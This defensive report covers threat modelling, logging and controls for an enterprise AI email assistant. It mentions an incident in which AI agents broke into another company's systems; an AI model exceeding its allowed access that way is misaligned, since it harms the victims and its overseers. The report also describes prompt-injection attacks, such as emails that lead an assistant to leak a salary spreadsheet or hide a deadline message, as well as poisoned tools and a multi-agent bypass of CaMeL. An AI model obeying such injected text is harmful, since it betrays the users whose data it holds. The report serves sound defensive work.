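ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, had 66 techniques and 46 narrower sub-techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE, and has grown since. Cunningham and Dotter report that a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now updates the catalogue every month. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics (MITRE ATLAS, 2026).

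ATLAS gives each technique a maturity level based on the strength of the evidence for it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic AI system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. ATT&CK, by contrast, relies mainly on public reports of incidents.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes short lists of the most serious security risks in software. In December 2025, it released a list of ten risks for AI agents, with contributions from more than 100 people (OWASP, 2025). These include hijacking an agent's goal, abusing its identity and privileges, and compromising its supply chain. A separate list covers applications built on language models, and its third version came out in August 2026.

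*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. NIST (2025) planned to update this taxonomy every year, but the March 2025 edition still seems to be the latest. According to Vassilev, a co-author, that edition expanded coverage of generative AI, including indirect prompt injection, agents and supply-chain attacks.

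To use a catalogue, a team first lists what the assistant reads, what it can do and who supplies its parts. It then goes through the entries, drops those that can't apply and rewrites the rest as scenarios about its own system. At five minutes each, the 112 entries ATLAS had in September 2025 would take only about nine hours.

The hidden-instruction attack on the email assistant is easy to find in threat catalogs. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* reproduces the ATLAS entry for malicious content placed where an agent's tool will retrieve it, which at this company could be an email that turns up when the assistant searches the mailbox. The assistant might then email the salary spreadsheet to the attacker, which would fall under another entry, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation.

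The catalogue also covers the courier add-on. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes attackers who alter a harmless tool that an agent already uses, for example by changing its description or redirecting its output. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool* cites a real-world case in which attackers stole private data through a poisoned MCP server, a program that connects agents to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

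D3FEND is MITRE's companion catalogue of defences. It normally links an attack to "artifacts", the files, network traffic and other digital objects that the attack affects and a defender could watch. It does not yet list artifacts for the two kinds of poisoning, so a company that adds them to its threat model cannot use D3FEND to find out which records would reveal these attacks.

Harm done through valid permissions is harder to look up. ATLAS describes what attackers do, so it is less helpful when no attacker is involved, such as when an employee asks the assistant to send a customer "everything about the late order" and the assistant attaches a confidential memo about a supplier. OWASP's entry on identity and privileges is more relevant, but the team still has to work out which of the employee's permissions could lead to harm.

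### Adding a category or dividing the system into layers

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, "A" for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, poisoned memory, unsafe tool calls and manipulated reasoning. It also automates the analysis. The user supplies a diagram of the system, and several AI models that can read images each list threats to its parts. Another AI model then combines the lists into one threat model with suggested fixes.

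A diagram of the email assistant would show the mailbox, the documents, the model, the software that runs its tool calls, and the courier add-on. Under "A", the team would probably find prompt injection where email reaches the model and unsafe tool calls where the model can send messages. The team could put the add-on under "A" or under tampering.

Bandara and colleagues used about 1,200 synthetic records, two-thirds to train the image-reading models and the rest for validation and testing. They report the models' error during training and show examples of their output before and after training. In a sample diagram, one model found only prompt injection before training, but afterward also found poisoned context and unsafe tool calls. They conclude that ASTRIDE is accurate, but they give no accuracy figure and don't compare ASTRIDE with ordinary STRIDE. The examples also can't separate the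 effect of the new category from the effect of the training.

MAESTRO takes a different approach and divides an agent system into seven layers. For the email assistant, they could be:

- **Foundation models:** the supplier's language model.
- **Data operations:** the mailbox and the company's documents.
- **Agent frameworks:** the software that turns the model's output into tool calls.
- **Deployment and infrastructure:** the supplier's servers and the employee's laptop.
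- **Evaluation and observability:** the records of what the assistant reads and does.
- **Security and compliance:** logins, permissions and audits.
- **Agent ecosystem:** the courier add-on and any other agents.

The team looks for threats in each layer and then for attacks that cross several. For example, a hidden instruction can enter with the data, influence the model and trigger a tool call that sends a file using the employee's permissions. The observability layer is a useful addition because it prompts the team to ask whether anyone records the text the model reads, a question few people would think of while looking at a diagram of mailboxes and servers.

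The published tests of MAESTRO are small. Ken Huang, who introduced the framework, and Steven Leath built it into a scanner that reads an agent's source code. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes a scan of a sample agent that could run commands, use files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, the scanner identified 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. It also traced a route from a user's text through the model to the computer's command line, without any check along the way.

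This is a useful result for a three-second scan. But the scanner covers only the first three layers, and Leath and Huang don't say how many threats it missed or how many plain STRIDE would have found. They also write that every agent with access to tools has critical findings. If so, a critical finding doesn't help a company tell which of these agents are unusually dangerous.

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, applied MAESTRO to an agent that monitors a network. They identified ten threats and gave each a risk score,

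$$R = P \times I \times E$$

where P is the likelihood of the threat, I its impact and E how easy it is to exploit. Each is a judgement of low, medium or high, which counts as 1, 2 or 3. A threat of medium likelihood, high impact and medium exploitability scores 12, but if somebody raises the likelihood to high, it scores 18. The ranking therefore depends heavily on individual guesses.

They tested two of the ten threats on a working prototype. In one test, they overloaded the agent by replaying recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets a second, which slowed its updates. It's unclear by how much, because one passage describes a roughly 13-fold increase in the delay and another describes a delay of up to 13 seconds. In the other test, they tampered with the log file that the agent used as its memory. The overload attack had the highest possible risk score, 27, although it is ordinary denial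 of service, which STRIDE has always included.

The layers are also ambiguous. Zambare and colleagues list each threat's main layer twice, and for at least three threats the two lists disagree. Supply-chain compromise, for example, is under security and compliance in one and under data operations in the other. This would make it hard to compare two companies' threat models or to decide who is responsible for a fix, though it needn't stop a team from finding a threat.

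### Whether STRIDE can represent attacks on AI

Bandara and colleagues write that STRIDE is poorly equipped for AI agents, and Zambare and colleagues call it inadequate. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that STRIDE assumes deterministic software, whereas a language model may respond differently to the same input.

EchoLeak, in which an outsider's email could make Copilot leak an employee's data, fits STRIDE's categories quite well. The leak is information disclosure. The sender gains the use of the employee's permissions, which is elevation of privilege. Copilot also acts on the sender's text as if it came from the employee, which is at least close to spoofing. Altering an add-on is tampering, and logs that can't show whether the employee or an attacker asked for a file create a repudiation problem.

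Other researchers have applied STRIDE to AI systems. Bandara and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Mauri and Damiani that used it on machine learning. Zambare and colleagues cite two groups that used it on applications built on language models and identified injection and privilege abuse as threats.

A competent team could still miss hidden instructions, most likely because of its diagram. People who use STRIDE usually draw a system as boxes joined by arrows and mark the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that they trust to different degrees. The arrow from the mailbox to the assistant would be labeled "email text". Because the mailbox belongs to the company, the arrow might not cross a trust boundary, and an analyst would probably ask only whether someone could read or alter the text on the way. If the label were "text from anyone, which the model may obey", the analyst would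 ask who can give the assistant instructions.

Databases are a good precedent. STRIDE has no category for SQL injection, but analysts know to look for it wherever a web form passes input to a database.

nccdavid (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, an article for the security consultancy NCC Group, changed the diagram in a similar way. It recommended treating a language model as a possible attacker and denying it access to anything that an attacker shouldn't have, especially if it reads untrusted data. Starting from a simple diagram with a model, a database and two interfaces, the article covered prompt injection, poisoned training data and copying a model through repeated queries. Some of these attacks were already well known, so this doesn't prove that the method would find new ones. But it needed only a different assumption about one box.

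Leath and Huang's own example also supports this explanation. Their scanner originally used STRIDE-LM, a version of STRIDE that adds lateral movement (an intruder's progress from one computer to another). It could flag a risky database query, but it didn't detect that a language model had written the query in response to a user's text. The scanner lacked information about where the query came from, which a more detailed diagram could have supplied without a new category.

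The difference between deterministic software and AI systems matters more when a team checks its fixes than when it lists threats. A team using STRIDE lists any threat that is possible, including an attack that works one time in a hundred. But while the team can fix SQL injection and cross it off the list, a filter against prompt injection only makes the attack less likely to succeed.

ASTRIDE's extra category could still be useful. STRIDE is a memory aid, and an "A" for AI agents might remind analysts to consider an email, which "elevation of privilege" may not. However, the new category overlaps with existing ones. A prompt injection that leaks salaries belongs under both "A" and information disclosure, so two analysts could easily file it differently.

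### Starting from unacceptable losses

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a safety engineering method, to find accidents that can happen even when every part of a system works as designed. In 2013 William Young and Leveson adapted it to security as STPA-Sec. Engineers have mostly used STPA on physical systems such as aircraft, but a company can follow the same steps for an email assistant.

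The company's managers first list the losses they can't accept, such as exposing confidential information or failing to meet a contract. The team then describes the situations that could lead to these losses. For example, the assistant might send a document that no employee meant to send, or an employee might not see a message she needs.

Next, the team draws a control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to each part of the system and what information comes back. The employee directs the assistant, the assistant directs the mail system and the add-on, and the IT department sets permissions. The team can see a weakness in this drawing before considering any attack. The employee learns what the assistant has done mainly from the assistant's own answers, so she can't correct an action the assistant doesn't report.

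The team then takes each action in the drawing and asks four questions about it. For sending a message, the answers might be:

- **Could taking the action cause a loss?** Yes, if the assistant attaches the salary spreadsheet.
- **Could failing to take it?** Yes, if a reply that accepts a contract never goes out.
- **Could doing it at the wrong time or in the wrong order?** Yes, if the reply goes out before the employee has checked the price.
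- **Could stopping too soon or continuing too long?** Yes, if the assistant keeps forwarding project documents to a contractor who has left.

The team looks for causes only after this step. The assistant might attach the spreadsheet because of hidden instructions in an email or because of text that the courier add-on returned. The employee's request might have been ambiguous, or the model might have chosen the wrong file. The company can set a requirement before it knows every cause, for example that no internal document leaves the company unless an employee has chosen both the document and the recipient.

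The question about failing to act is particularly useful. In one scenario from the public competition described earlier, a marketing email contained an instruction for the assistant to hide a message about a contract deadline. Asking what happens if the assistant leaves a message out of its summary should reveal this threat, which a team thinking only about stolen data would probably overlook.

This method takes more work than going through a catalogue. Suppose the employee, the IT department and the assistant have eight actions between them. Asking four questions about each action gives 32 questions. If half of them reveal a problem, and each problem has five plausible causes, the team has 80 scenarios to consider. The team also needs people who know the business, because a security analyst may not know that a late reply can lose the company a contract.

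### The same assistant under each method

The table applies each method to the email assistant as a worked example. It can't show which method is best, because anyone who fills it in today already knows about the three problems.

| Method | Hidden instructions | Valid permissions | Tampered add-on | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogues | Found directly, through entries on prompt injection and poisoned content | Found in general terms; the team must work out which permissions matter | Found directly, through entries on poisoned tools and supply chains | Attacks that nobody has published, and losses peculiar to the company |
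| ASTRIDE | Found under "A", if the diagram shows outside text reaching the model | Found under elevation of privilege, if the diagram shows whose permissions the assistant uses | Found under "A" or tampering, if the add-on is in the diagram | Parts and connections that the diagram leaves out |
| MAESTRO | Found as a route from the data through the model to a tool call | Found by following that route into the security layer | Found in the agent ecosystem layer | Harm to the business that no layer suggests |
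| STPA-Sec | Found as one possible cause of an unwanted message, if somebody knows about prompt injection | Found directly, because the questions apply to permitted actions too | Found as another possible cause of the same message | Losses and actions that nobody lists, and technical details of the attack |

STPA-Sec has the clearest advantage when the assistant acts with valid permissions. A team using the other methods mostly considers what an attacker could do to the system, so it may overlook an action that the system allows. With STPA-Sec, the team considers whether the action would cause a loss, even if the assistant had permission. The catalogue is better for the add-on because it describes how attackers have tampered with tools, so the team doesn't have to work this out for itself.

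### Whether a longer catalogue solves the problem

If security tools miss attacks because they rely on lists of known ones, a longer list seems a poor remedy. A company that adds every ATLAS entry to its threat model will be better prepared for prompt injection and poisoned add-ons, but perhaps not for attacks that ATLAS doesn't list yet.

The catalogues can help widen a threat model because they don't rely only on recorded incidents. ATLAS includes techniques that have been demonstrated only in research, and OWASP also uses expert judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the August 2026 list, although relatively few recorded incidents involved it. That ranking was probably sensible, since the low count may only reflect poor detection.

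Still, incidents strongly influence these lists. OWASP (2026) says the August edition drew on research from thousands of real incidents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* praises the agents' list because it comes "from real incidents, not theory". Basing a list on incidents is good for deciding what to fix first, but it makes the list less useful for anticipating new threats.

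Broad entries help too. "Prompt injection" covers wordings that no attacker has tried yet, much as the certutil rule covers attackers who have nothing to do with BabyShark. But some attack methods fit no entry, including four used in the distillation campaigns.

Starting from losses avoids more of the problem, because the number of harmful actions doesn't grow each time somebody invents an attack. Sending the salary spreadsheet to an outsider is the same action whether the cause is an email, an add-on, a poisoned model or something nobody has thought of. A requirement that prevents the action also covers unknown causes.

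STPA-Sec doesn't avoid the problem completely. In EchoLeak, data leaked when a program displayed Copilot's answer and automatically fetched an image. A team using STPA-Sec in 2024 would have listed "send a message" among the assistant's actions, but it might not have listed "show the employee an answer" as a way to send data out. Somebody who knew that fetching an image can leak data would have added it, but people mostly learn such things from earlier attacks.

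A team can also leave a loss off its list. An AI supplier that listed only the theft of its weights and the interruption of its service would have had no reason to worry about a paying customer who saved the model's answers. If the supplier had also listed "a rival acquires our model's abilities", it would have had to ask how that could happen, and distillation is one of the more obvious ways.

STPA-Sec's findings are also less precise than catalogue entries. "The assistant sends a document that nobody meant to send" describes the danger well, but an analyst can't turn it into a detection rule because mail logs don't record intent. A catalogue entry on poisoned tools at least suggests checking whether a tool's description has changed.

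It therefore makes sense to combine the methods. A company could use STPA-Sec to analyse the few actions that could hurt it most, such as sending messages outside the company, and use ATLAS to suggest what might cause them. This would take much less work than analysing every action. If ATLAS did not list a cause, the team would still know that the action was dangerous.

### Listed threats and tested threats

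A threat model can also become too wide, because researchers can describe threats much faster than anyone can test them. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 66 studies of AI agents and identified 32 families of threat. To see what researchers had tested, it then examined 22 studies in which they attacked a working agent and published at least some of their code, prompts or data.

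The 22 studies concentrated on prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory and attacks through tools. They included less work on deceiving the people who supervise an agent or on attacks that persist across sessions. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Only seven tested a defence, and that number doesn't show how good the defences were or whether the attackers adapted to them.

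Baek and colleagues also examined 11 benchmarks, but ten came from the same studies, so the benchmarks are not independent evidence. Ten of the 11 cover single agents. They stress that the gaps are in the studies they selected and may not exist in the field as a whole. They excluded tests without public materials, as well as attacks on language models that don't involve an agent, such as ordinary copying of a model.

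For the email assistant, the evidence on hidden instructions is fairly good. The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases in simulated settings that include email and banking. MCPTox covers tampered add-ons, with 1,348 malicious cases based on 353 real tools from 45 live servers. But these studies provide less evidence about attackers who wear employees down with approval requests.

Studies may also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Baek and colleagues distinguish between changing a model's response, changing what an agent plans or does, and causing a verified harmful effect. The email assistant might mention an attacker's request in its answer, draft a message to the attacker, or send the salary spreadsheet. Only sending the spreadsheet certainly exposes the salaries, but a study could count any of the three towards its "attack success rate".

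ATLAS's maturity levels make a similar distinction. A company could use them to deal first with techniques that attackers have used in real incidents, and then with those that have worked on realistic systems. But a low maturity level means only that the evidence is limited. If an untested threat could cause an unacceptable loss, the company may want to test it on its own assistant before setting it aside.

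Much less evidence exists about the methods themselves. The tests of ASTRIDE and MAESTRO didn't include a comparison with plain STRIDE on the same system, and there seems to be no published trial comparing a catalogue, an extended version of STRIDE and STPA-Sec on one AI agent. Such a trial could give separate teams the same design documents and record the hours each team spent and the number of threats it found. A year later, the organisers would check which team's threat model covered the attacks discovered during that year, because the teams could not have known about those attacks in advance.

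## Turning a wider threat model into logs, alerts and restrictions

To detect an attack it has added to its threat model, a company still has to record the right events, write a rule that matches the attack, and have an analyst investigate the alert. Some attacks will get through anyway, so the company should also limit how much harm its AI assistant can do.

### What to record about an AI assistant

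If the email assistant has sent the salary spreadsheet to an outsider, an investigator needs five records to find out why.

| Record | Example | What it tells the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | "Answer the customer's question about the late delivery" | Whether she wanted the assistant to send the spreadsheet |
| The text the assistant retrieved, and its source | An email from an unknown outside address | Who could have influenced the model |
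| Each tool call | "Send message", with the recipient and attachment | What the assistant did |
| The account | The employee's account, with a note that the assistant was using it | Whether the employee or the assistant sent the message |
| A task number on all of these | Task 2093 | What the assistant had read before it sent the message |

The task number is easy to overlook. Without it, the investigator may have a list of emails the assistant read on Tuesday and a list of messages it sent, but will have to guess which emails led to which messages.

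*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how readily a language model can make such guesses. The study used 64 cases from saved runs of AI agents in a simulated bank. In each case, the agent had submitted a value, such as an account number, and had usually cited its source with a short label such as "in-3". Two language models investigated the cases. When the evidence left out the table that matched labels to records, one of them, Sonnet, still found every earlier record containing the value. But in 26 of the 28 cases that required the missing table, Sonnet said which record the agent had cited, although it had no way of knowing. It was right in 22 of the 26, probably because there was often only one plausible candidate. An investigator can't rely on there being only one candidate after an attack, when several emails may contain the same address. Adding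 the table improved both models' findings.

A company should also log the answers that the assistant displays. In EchoLeak, the data left through the displayed answer, so a log of tool calls alone would not have shown the theft.

Software makers have started to agree on a format for these records. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of the open telemetry standard OpenTelemetry, has fields for the conversation's identifier, the retrieved documents, and the arguments and result of each tool call. But this part of the standard is still in development, and its most useful fields are optional. With the default settings, a company might learn that the assistant used its "send message" tool, but not who received the message or what was attached. OpenTelemetry advises against recording the model's inputs and outputs by default because they are large and often sensitive.

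Microsoft automatically logs each use of its Copilot if a company has auditing switched on. The record includes the user, the time, any add-ons, and references to the files and emails that Copilot accessed. In a case like EchoLeak, the record should show that Copilot had read the attacker's email. It identifies the email only by a number, so an analyst would still need the mail log to learn that it came from outside. The record also has a field for jailbreak attempts, but that field describes the user's prompt, so it may not reveal instructions hidden in an email.

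For agents that companies build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says the audit log contains only an identifier for the conversation. Microsoft stores the text separately, lets companies set its retention period to zero days, and doesn't log some channels. But another Microsoft page lists the content of prompts among the logged details. The two pages may describe different products, and a company can find out what is recorded only by checking its own logs.

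### An alert rule and its false alarms

With these records, a company could write a rule for the stolen spreadsheet:

```
IF, within one task, the assistant
    read text that came from outside the company
    AND then sent something to an outside address
    AND what it sent included internal material
    AND the employee had not chosen that address
THEN raise an alert
```

The employee has chosen an address if it appears in her request, or if she asked the assistant to reply to a particular message from that address. Ordinary code can check this. A language model could judge harder cases, but hidden instructions might influence that model too.

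We can estimate the false alarms for a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees who each give the assistant 20 tasks a day. The percentages below are guesses, which a real company should replace with counts from its own logs.

| Condition | Share of remaining tasks that meet it | Tasks left per day |
|---|---|---|
| Any task | | 20,000 |
| Read text from outside | 30% | 6,000 |
| Then sent something outside | 10% | 600 |
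| Included internal material | 20% | 120 |
| Employee had not chosen the address | 10% | 12 |

Checking 12 false alarms a day, at 15 minutes each, would take an analyst three hours. Without the last condition, checking false alarms would take 30 hours of analysts' time a day, and with only the first two conditions it would take 150 hours. The rule therefore depends on the log including the employee's request, which is one of the records that companies are most likely to leave out.

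If a real attack happens once a month, the analysts will see about 240 false alarms for each one. That is still a poor ratio, for the base-rate reasons Axelsson described. But each alert comes with the request, the outside text and the message, so many should take much less than 15 minutes to review.

The rule would also miss an attacker who poses as a customer, waits for the employee to ask the assistant for a reply, and gets the assistant to attach the spreadsheet. The employee chose the address, so the rule would not trigger an alert. The company could add an alert for messages that contain a confidential document the employee did not name. Microsoft includes each file's sensitivity label in its Copilot records, which would make this possible. If 5% of the other 108 messages contained such a document, the new alert would add about five false alarms a day.

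Deciding whether a message "included internal material" is easy for an attachment but hard for text, because the assistant can paraphrase or encode the material. The cautious solution is to count every message the assistant sends after reading an internal document. This catches more attacks but probably causes many more false alarms.

### Permissions and approval

An analyst who gets an alert after an email has been sent can't take the email back. Restrictions can stop it from being sent, even if nobody has noticed the attack.

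The simplest restriction is to give the assistant less access. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant that can read her whole mailbox to summarize one email thread. The company could limit the assistant to that thread during the task. This works less well for a question about a late delivery, because the assistant has to search for the relevant messages.

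Tallam also suggests reducing the assistant's permissions during a task. Once the assistant has read a confidential document, it can no longer send anything outside the organization. This would stop the salary theft however the attacker worded the email, but it would also block some legitimate work, such as sending a confidential quotation to the customer who asked for it.

Human approval is a compromise. On the assumptions above, the assistant sends internal material outside in 120 tasks a day, so each employee would get a request for approval about once every eight working days. The employee can also judge the request better than an analyst, because she knows what she asked the assistant to do. The request should show the recipient and attachments from the tool call rather than the assistant's summary, which could be misleading because an attacker may have told the assistant what to write.

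Tallam recommends requiring approval for any action that sends information outside the company, whatever tool the assistant uses. If the company requires approval only for emails to outsiders, the assistant can still add an outsider to a meeting, and the calendar invitation will send that person the details. Asking for approval too often is also a risk, because people who get many requests with little context start approving them without reading them.

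### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Permissions and approval don't stop an outsider's email from influencing what the assistant tries to do. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, removes most of that influence. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. For the question about the late delivery, the steps might be:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request, but none of her email. It writes a short program to find the customer's latest message, extract the order number, look up the delivery date, draft a reply and send it to the customer.
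2. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the customer's message and returns the order number.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the company's rules.

If the customer's message contains an instruction to email the salary spreadsheet to someone else, the planning model never reads it. The second model reads it but can't send anything. The attacker may be able to change the order number or the wording of the reply, but can't add a step to the program.

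The labels are necessary because some programs take an important detail from untrusted text. An employee might ask the assistant to "send Bob the document he wants", and an attacker who can alter Bob's message could change which document the assistant selects. With a suitable rule, the software would refuse to send a document to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

CaMeL does less to keep what the assistant writes accurate. If the second model summarises the inbox, a marketing email could still cause it to omit the message about the contract deadline. The design also relies on the planning model to write a reasonable program. It isn't meant for cases in which agents themselves choose harmful actions. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) mentions one such case, a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

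According to Tallam, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues later measured a larger loss when they tried CaMeL with five models on 112 tasks from a benchmark on managing industrial equipment. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the failures occurred because the planning model has to write the whole program before anyone has looked at the data. A program written for one order can't adapt if the customer's message turns out to concern two.

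They also found a weakness when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information on job applicants, then asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent put the summary into its written request, and the messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent therefore followed an instruction hidden in the database and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The fix was to pass data between agents separately from instructions.

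In a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. Each model faced 949 attempts in each set-up, so its true rate with the fix could still be as high as 0.4%. The fix lowered the agents' success rate on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

The 12.9% is an average of very different results. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. On this benchmark, adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would therefore make it somewhat less useful with no measurable gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, and point to the public competition described earlier, in which no model resisted every attack. The reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is that attackers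 may adapt and find attacks the benchmark doesn't include.

Strict checks on where data came from can greatly reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. *SPA* (2026) tested an agent that also plans before it acts. Adding the checks cut successful attacks from four of 949 to none, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53% to 29%. The software mostly rejected plans that used text from an untrusted source in a more sensitive tool, but a lot of office work requires doing this. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports that giving the sensitive tools only to specific agents can reduce this loss of completed tasks.

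The checks can also have gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies holes in CaMeL's defences and finds that some kinds of task require weaker defences. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain one of the holes. A program might set the recipient to the sales team, then change it to the refunds team if the email mentions a refund. If the email doesn't mention a refund, the recipient remains the sales team and keeps its "trusted" label, even though the outsider's text determined the choice.

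*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before any of it runs. In the paper's example, an agent that helps a security team must get approval before it disconnects a computer. CaMeL might not detect that the approval is missing until the last step, after a long investigation. CaMeLoT detects the problem in advance and prompts the planning model to correct it. It can also require the agent to eventually do something, such as close or escalate every incident it opens. This is useful for the losses that STPA-Sec traces to the assistant failing to act. The check may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops.

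Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), who promote a rival framework in *A2AS*, object that CaMeL adds delay, uses more tokens and requires developers to restructure their applications. The last objection still matters to most companies. A company that buys its assistant from a supplier can change permissions and approval settings itself, but it would have to persuade the supplier to adopt a design like CaMeL.

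### The five-plane proposal

Tallam's architecture is designed to combine permissions, approval and records in one system. A "reasoning plane" decides whether the agent may take each step. Four other planes, for networks, identities, endpoints and data, carry out the decision using the company's existing tools. The system can intervene at seven points, from the agent's first plan to the final audit record. It can allow or refuse an action, pause or postpone it, change its details, reduce the agent's permissions, ask a person, or undo the action afterwards.

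This is a proposal, and Tallam tested only the core of the decision software, with a simulated agent and simulated planes. In 5,000 random chains of delegation, in which one agent passes some of its permissions to another, the software always calculated the right permissions. It also refused all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission the agent didn't have. Decisions took 5 to 15 microseconds on average.

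Another test checked whether the software could detect tampering with the records. Each record contained a code calculated from the one before, so deleting a record would break the chain. The software detected 88.2% of deletions. It missed those at the end of the chain, where no later record refers to the missing one, but detected them all once it also kept a separate note of the latest record. This tamper detection could be useful by itself, since *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, found no established protection against tampering in the systems it reviewed.

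These results show that the software follows its specification, but the tests included no real language model or mailbox, so they don't show how many attacks the architecture would stop or how much work it would block. Tallam acknowledges this and invites others to run a full evaluation. Tallam also makes the plausible but untested argument that better control makes agents more useful overall, because companies will use agents they would otherwise consider too dangerous.

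There are practical obstacles too. Most agent software lets outside programs intervene when the agent makes a tool call, but little of it shows them the agent's plan beforehand. The system also can't reverse every action, such as sending an email, though it can restore a cancelled meeting.

### Testing each stage

A company can test its records, rules and analysts by staging a harmless attack. A tester uses an outside account to send an employee an email containing a hidden instruction to send a file called "salaries" to another address. The file contains invented figures, and the company owns both addresses. The tester then checks whether the logs contain all five records, whether the rule raised an alert, and whether an analyst investigated it.

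The assistant may ignore the instruction, which is good news about the model but leaves the logs and rules untested. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoided this problem in its tests of restrictions on agents by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker already controlled the model. A company could do the same with its decoy file.

Counting the results at each stage helps show which stage to improve first. In an invented example, a company stages 20 attacks. The logs fully record 18 of them, the detection rule raises an alert for 12, and analysts investigate six, so the company catches 30%. A perfect rule would raise alerts for all 18 recorded attacks, and if analysts still investigated half of the alerts, the company would catch nine attacks. If analysts instead investigated every alert from the existing rule, the company would catch 12.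 This company should therefore get more of its alerts investigated before it buys a better detector.

CoSAI recommends that a security team respond to a manipulated model by slowing or limiting access to it, filtering its output for sensitive data, and preserving the prompts and responses. It says that isolating an infected computer or blocking an address won't deal with the problem. After taking these steps, the team has to work out which earlier decisions the attack influenced. Staging an attack can show how long the response takes and whether anyone knows who is allowed to switch the assistant off.

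The analysts shouldn't know which alerts are tests, but somebody should keep a list of the tests. Otherwise a forgotten test could look like a real attacker, as the undocumented scanner at the Illinois centre did. The tests are also worth repeating whenever the supplier updates the assistant or the security team adds an exclusion, because either change can stop a rule from firing without anyone noticing.

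### Storage, privacy and analysts' time

Agents produce a lot of text because the software usually sends the model the whole conversation again at each step. If a task takes ten steps with 50 kilobytes of text each, 20,000 tasks a day would produce 10 gigabytes. Storing each retrieved text once would reduce this to perhaps one gigabyte. Either amount is cheap to store on disk but could cost much more in a central log system that charges by volume.

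Privacy is a harder problem, because a complete log would contain copies of salary details, medical notes and whatever employees have confided to the assistant. That would make the log an attractive target for attackers. For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing such text separately, with a reference in the main log, so that companies can restrict who reads it. Analysts could then search the main log every day and open the text only when they have an alert to investigate.

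If the log holds only a reference to an email, the text is lost when the email is deleted. Tallam describes a hidden instruction that tells the assistant to forward the finance team's messages and then delete the email containing the instruction. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text for tasks in which the assistant read something from outside and then sent something out. On the earlier assumptions, that is 600 of the 20,000 daily tasks, or 3%.

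Analysts' time is probably the largest cost. An alert rule that takes up three hours of their time a day uses 750 hours over 250 working days. At $80 an hour, that comes to $60,000 a year, even if the rule never catches an attack.

### How much to spend

Whether this is worth the money depends on what else the company could spend it on. Verizon's widely cited annual report on data breaches (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, making this the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. That was up from 20% a year earlier, according to Security Point Break (2026), while the share that began with stolen or misused passwords fell to 13%. Part of that fall came from a change in how Verizon classifies breaches. Together the two methods account for 44% of breaches, so a company that deals with both still has many other familiar problems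 to address.

The report covers more than 22,000 breaches, so its evidence is much better than any we have about attacks on AI assistants. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) adds that companies have become worse at fixing known flaws. Tenable sells software for finding such flaws, but the finding still supports spending on familiar threats first.

However, the data come from Verizon itself, incident investigators, law enforcement and industry, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, so they leave out attacks that nobody noticed. They also cover incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes, when fewer companies had given AI agents access to their systems. And if 31% of breaches begin with a software flaw, a company can't infer from that how likely it is to be breached, or how much it would lose.

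For that, the company has to make its own estimates:

$$\text{expected loss per year} = \text{likelihood per year} \times \text{damage}$$

Suppose a company puts the chance of a break-in through unpatched software at 10% a year and the damage at $3 million, so the expected loss is $300,000 a year. It thinks a theft through its AI assistant would cost $2 million, but its estimates of the annual likelihood range from 0.5% to 10%, so the expected loss ranges from $10,000 to $200,000 a year.

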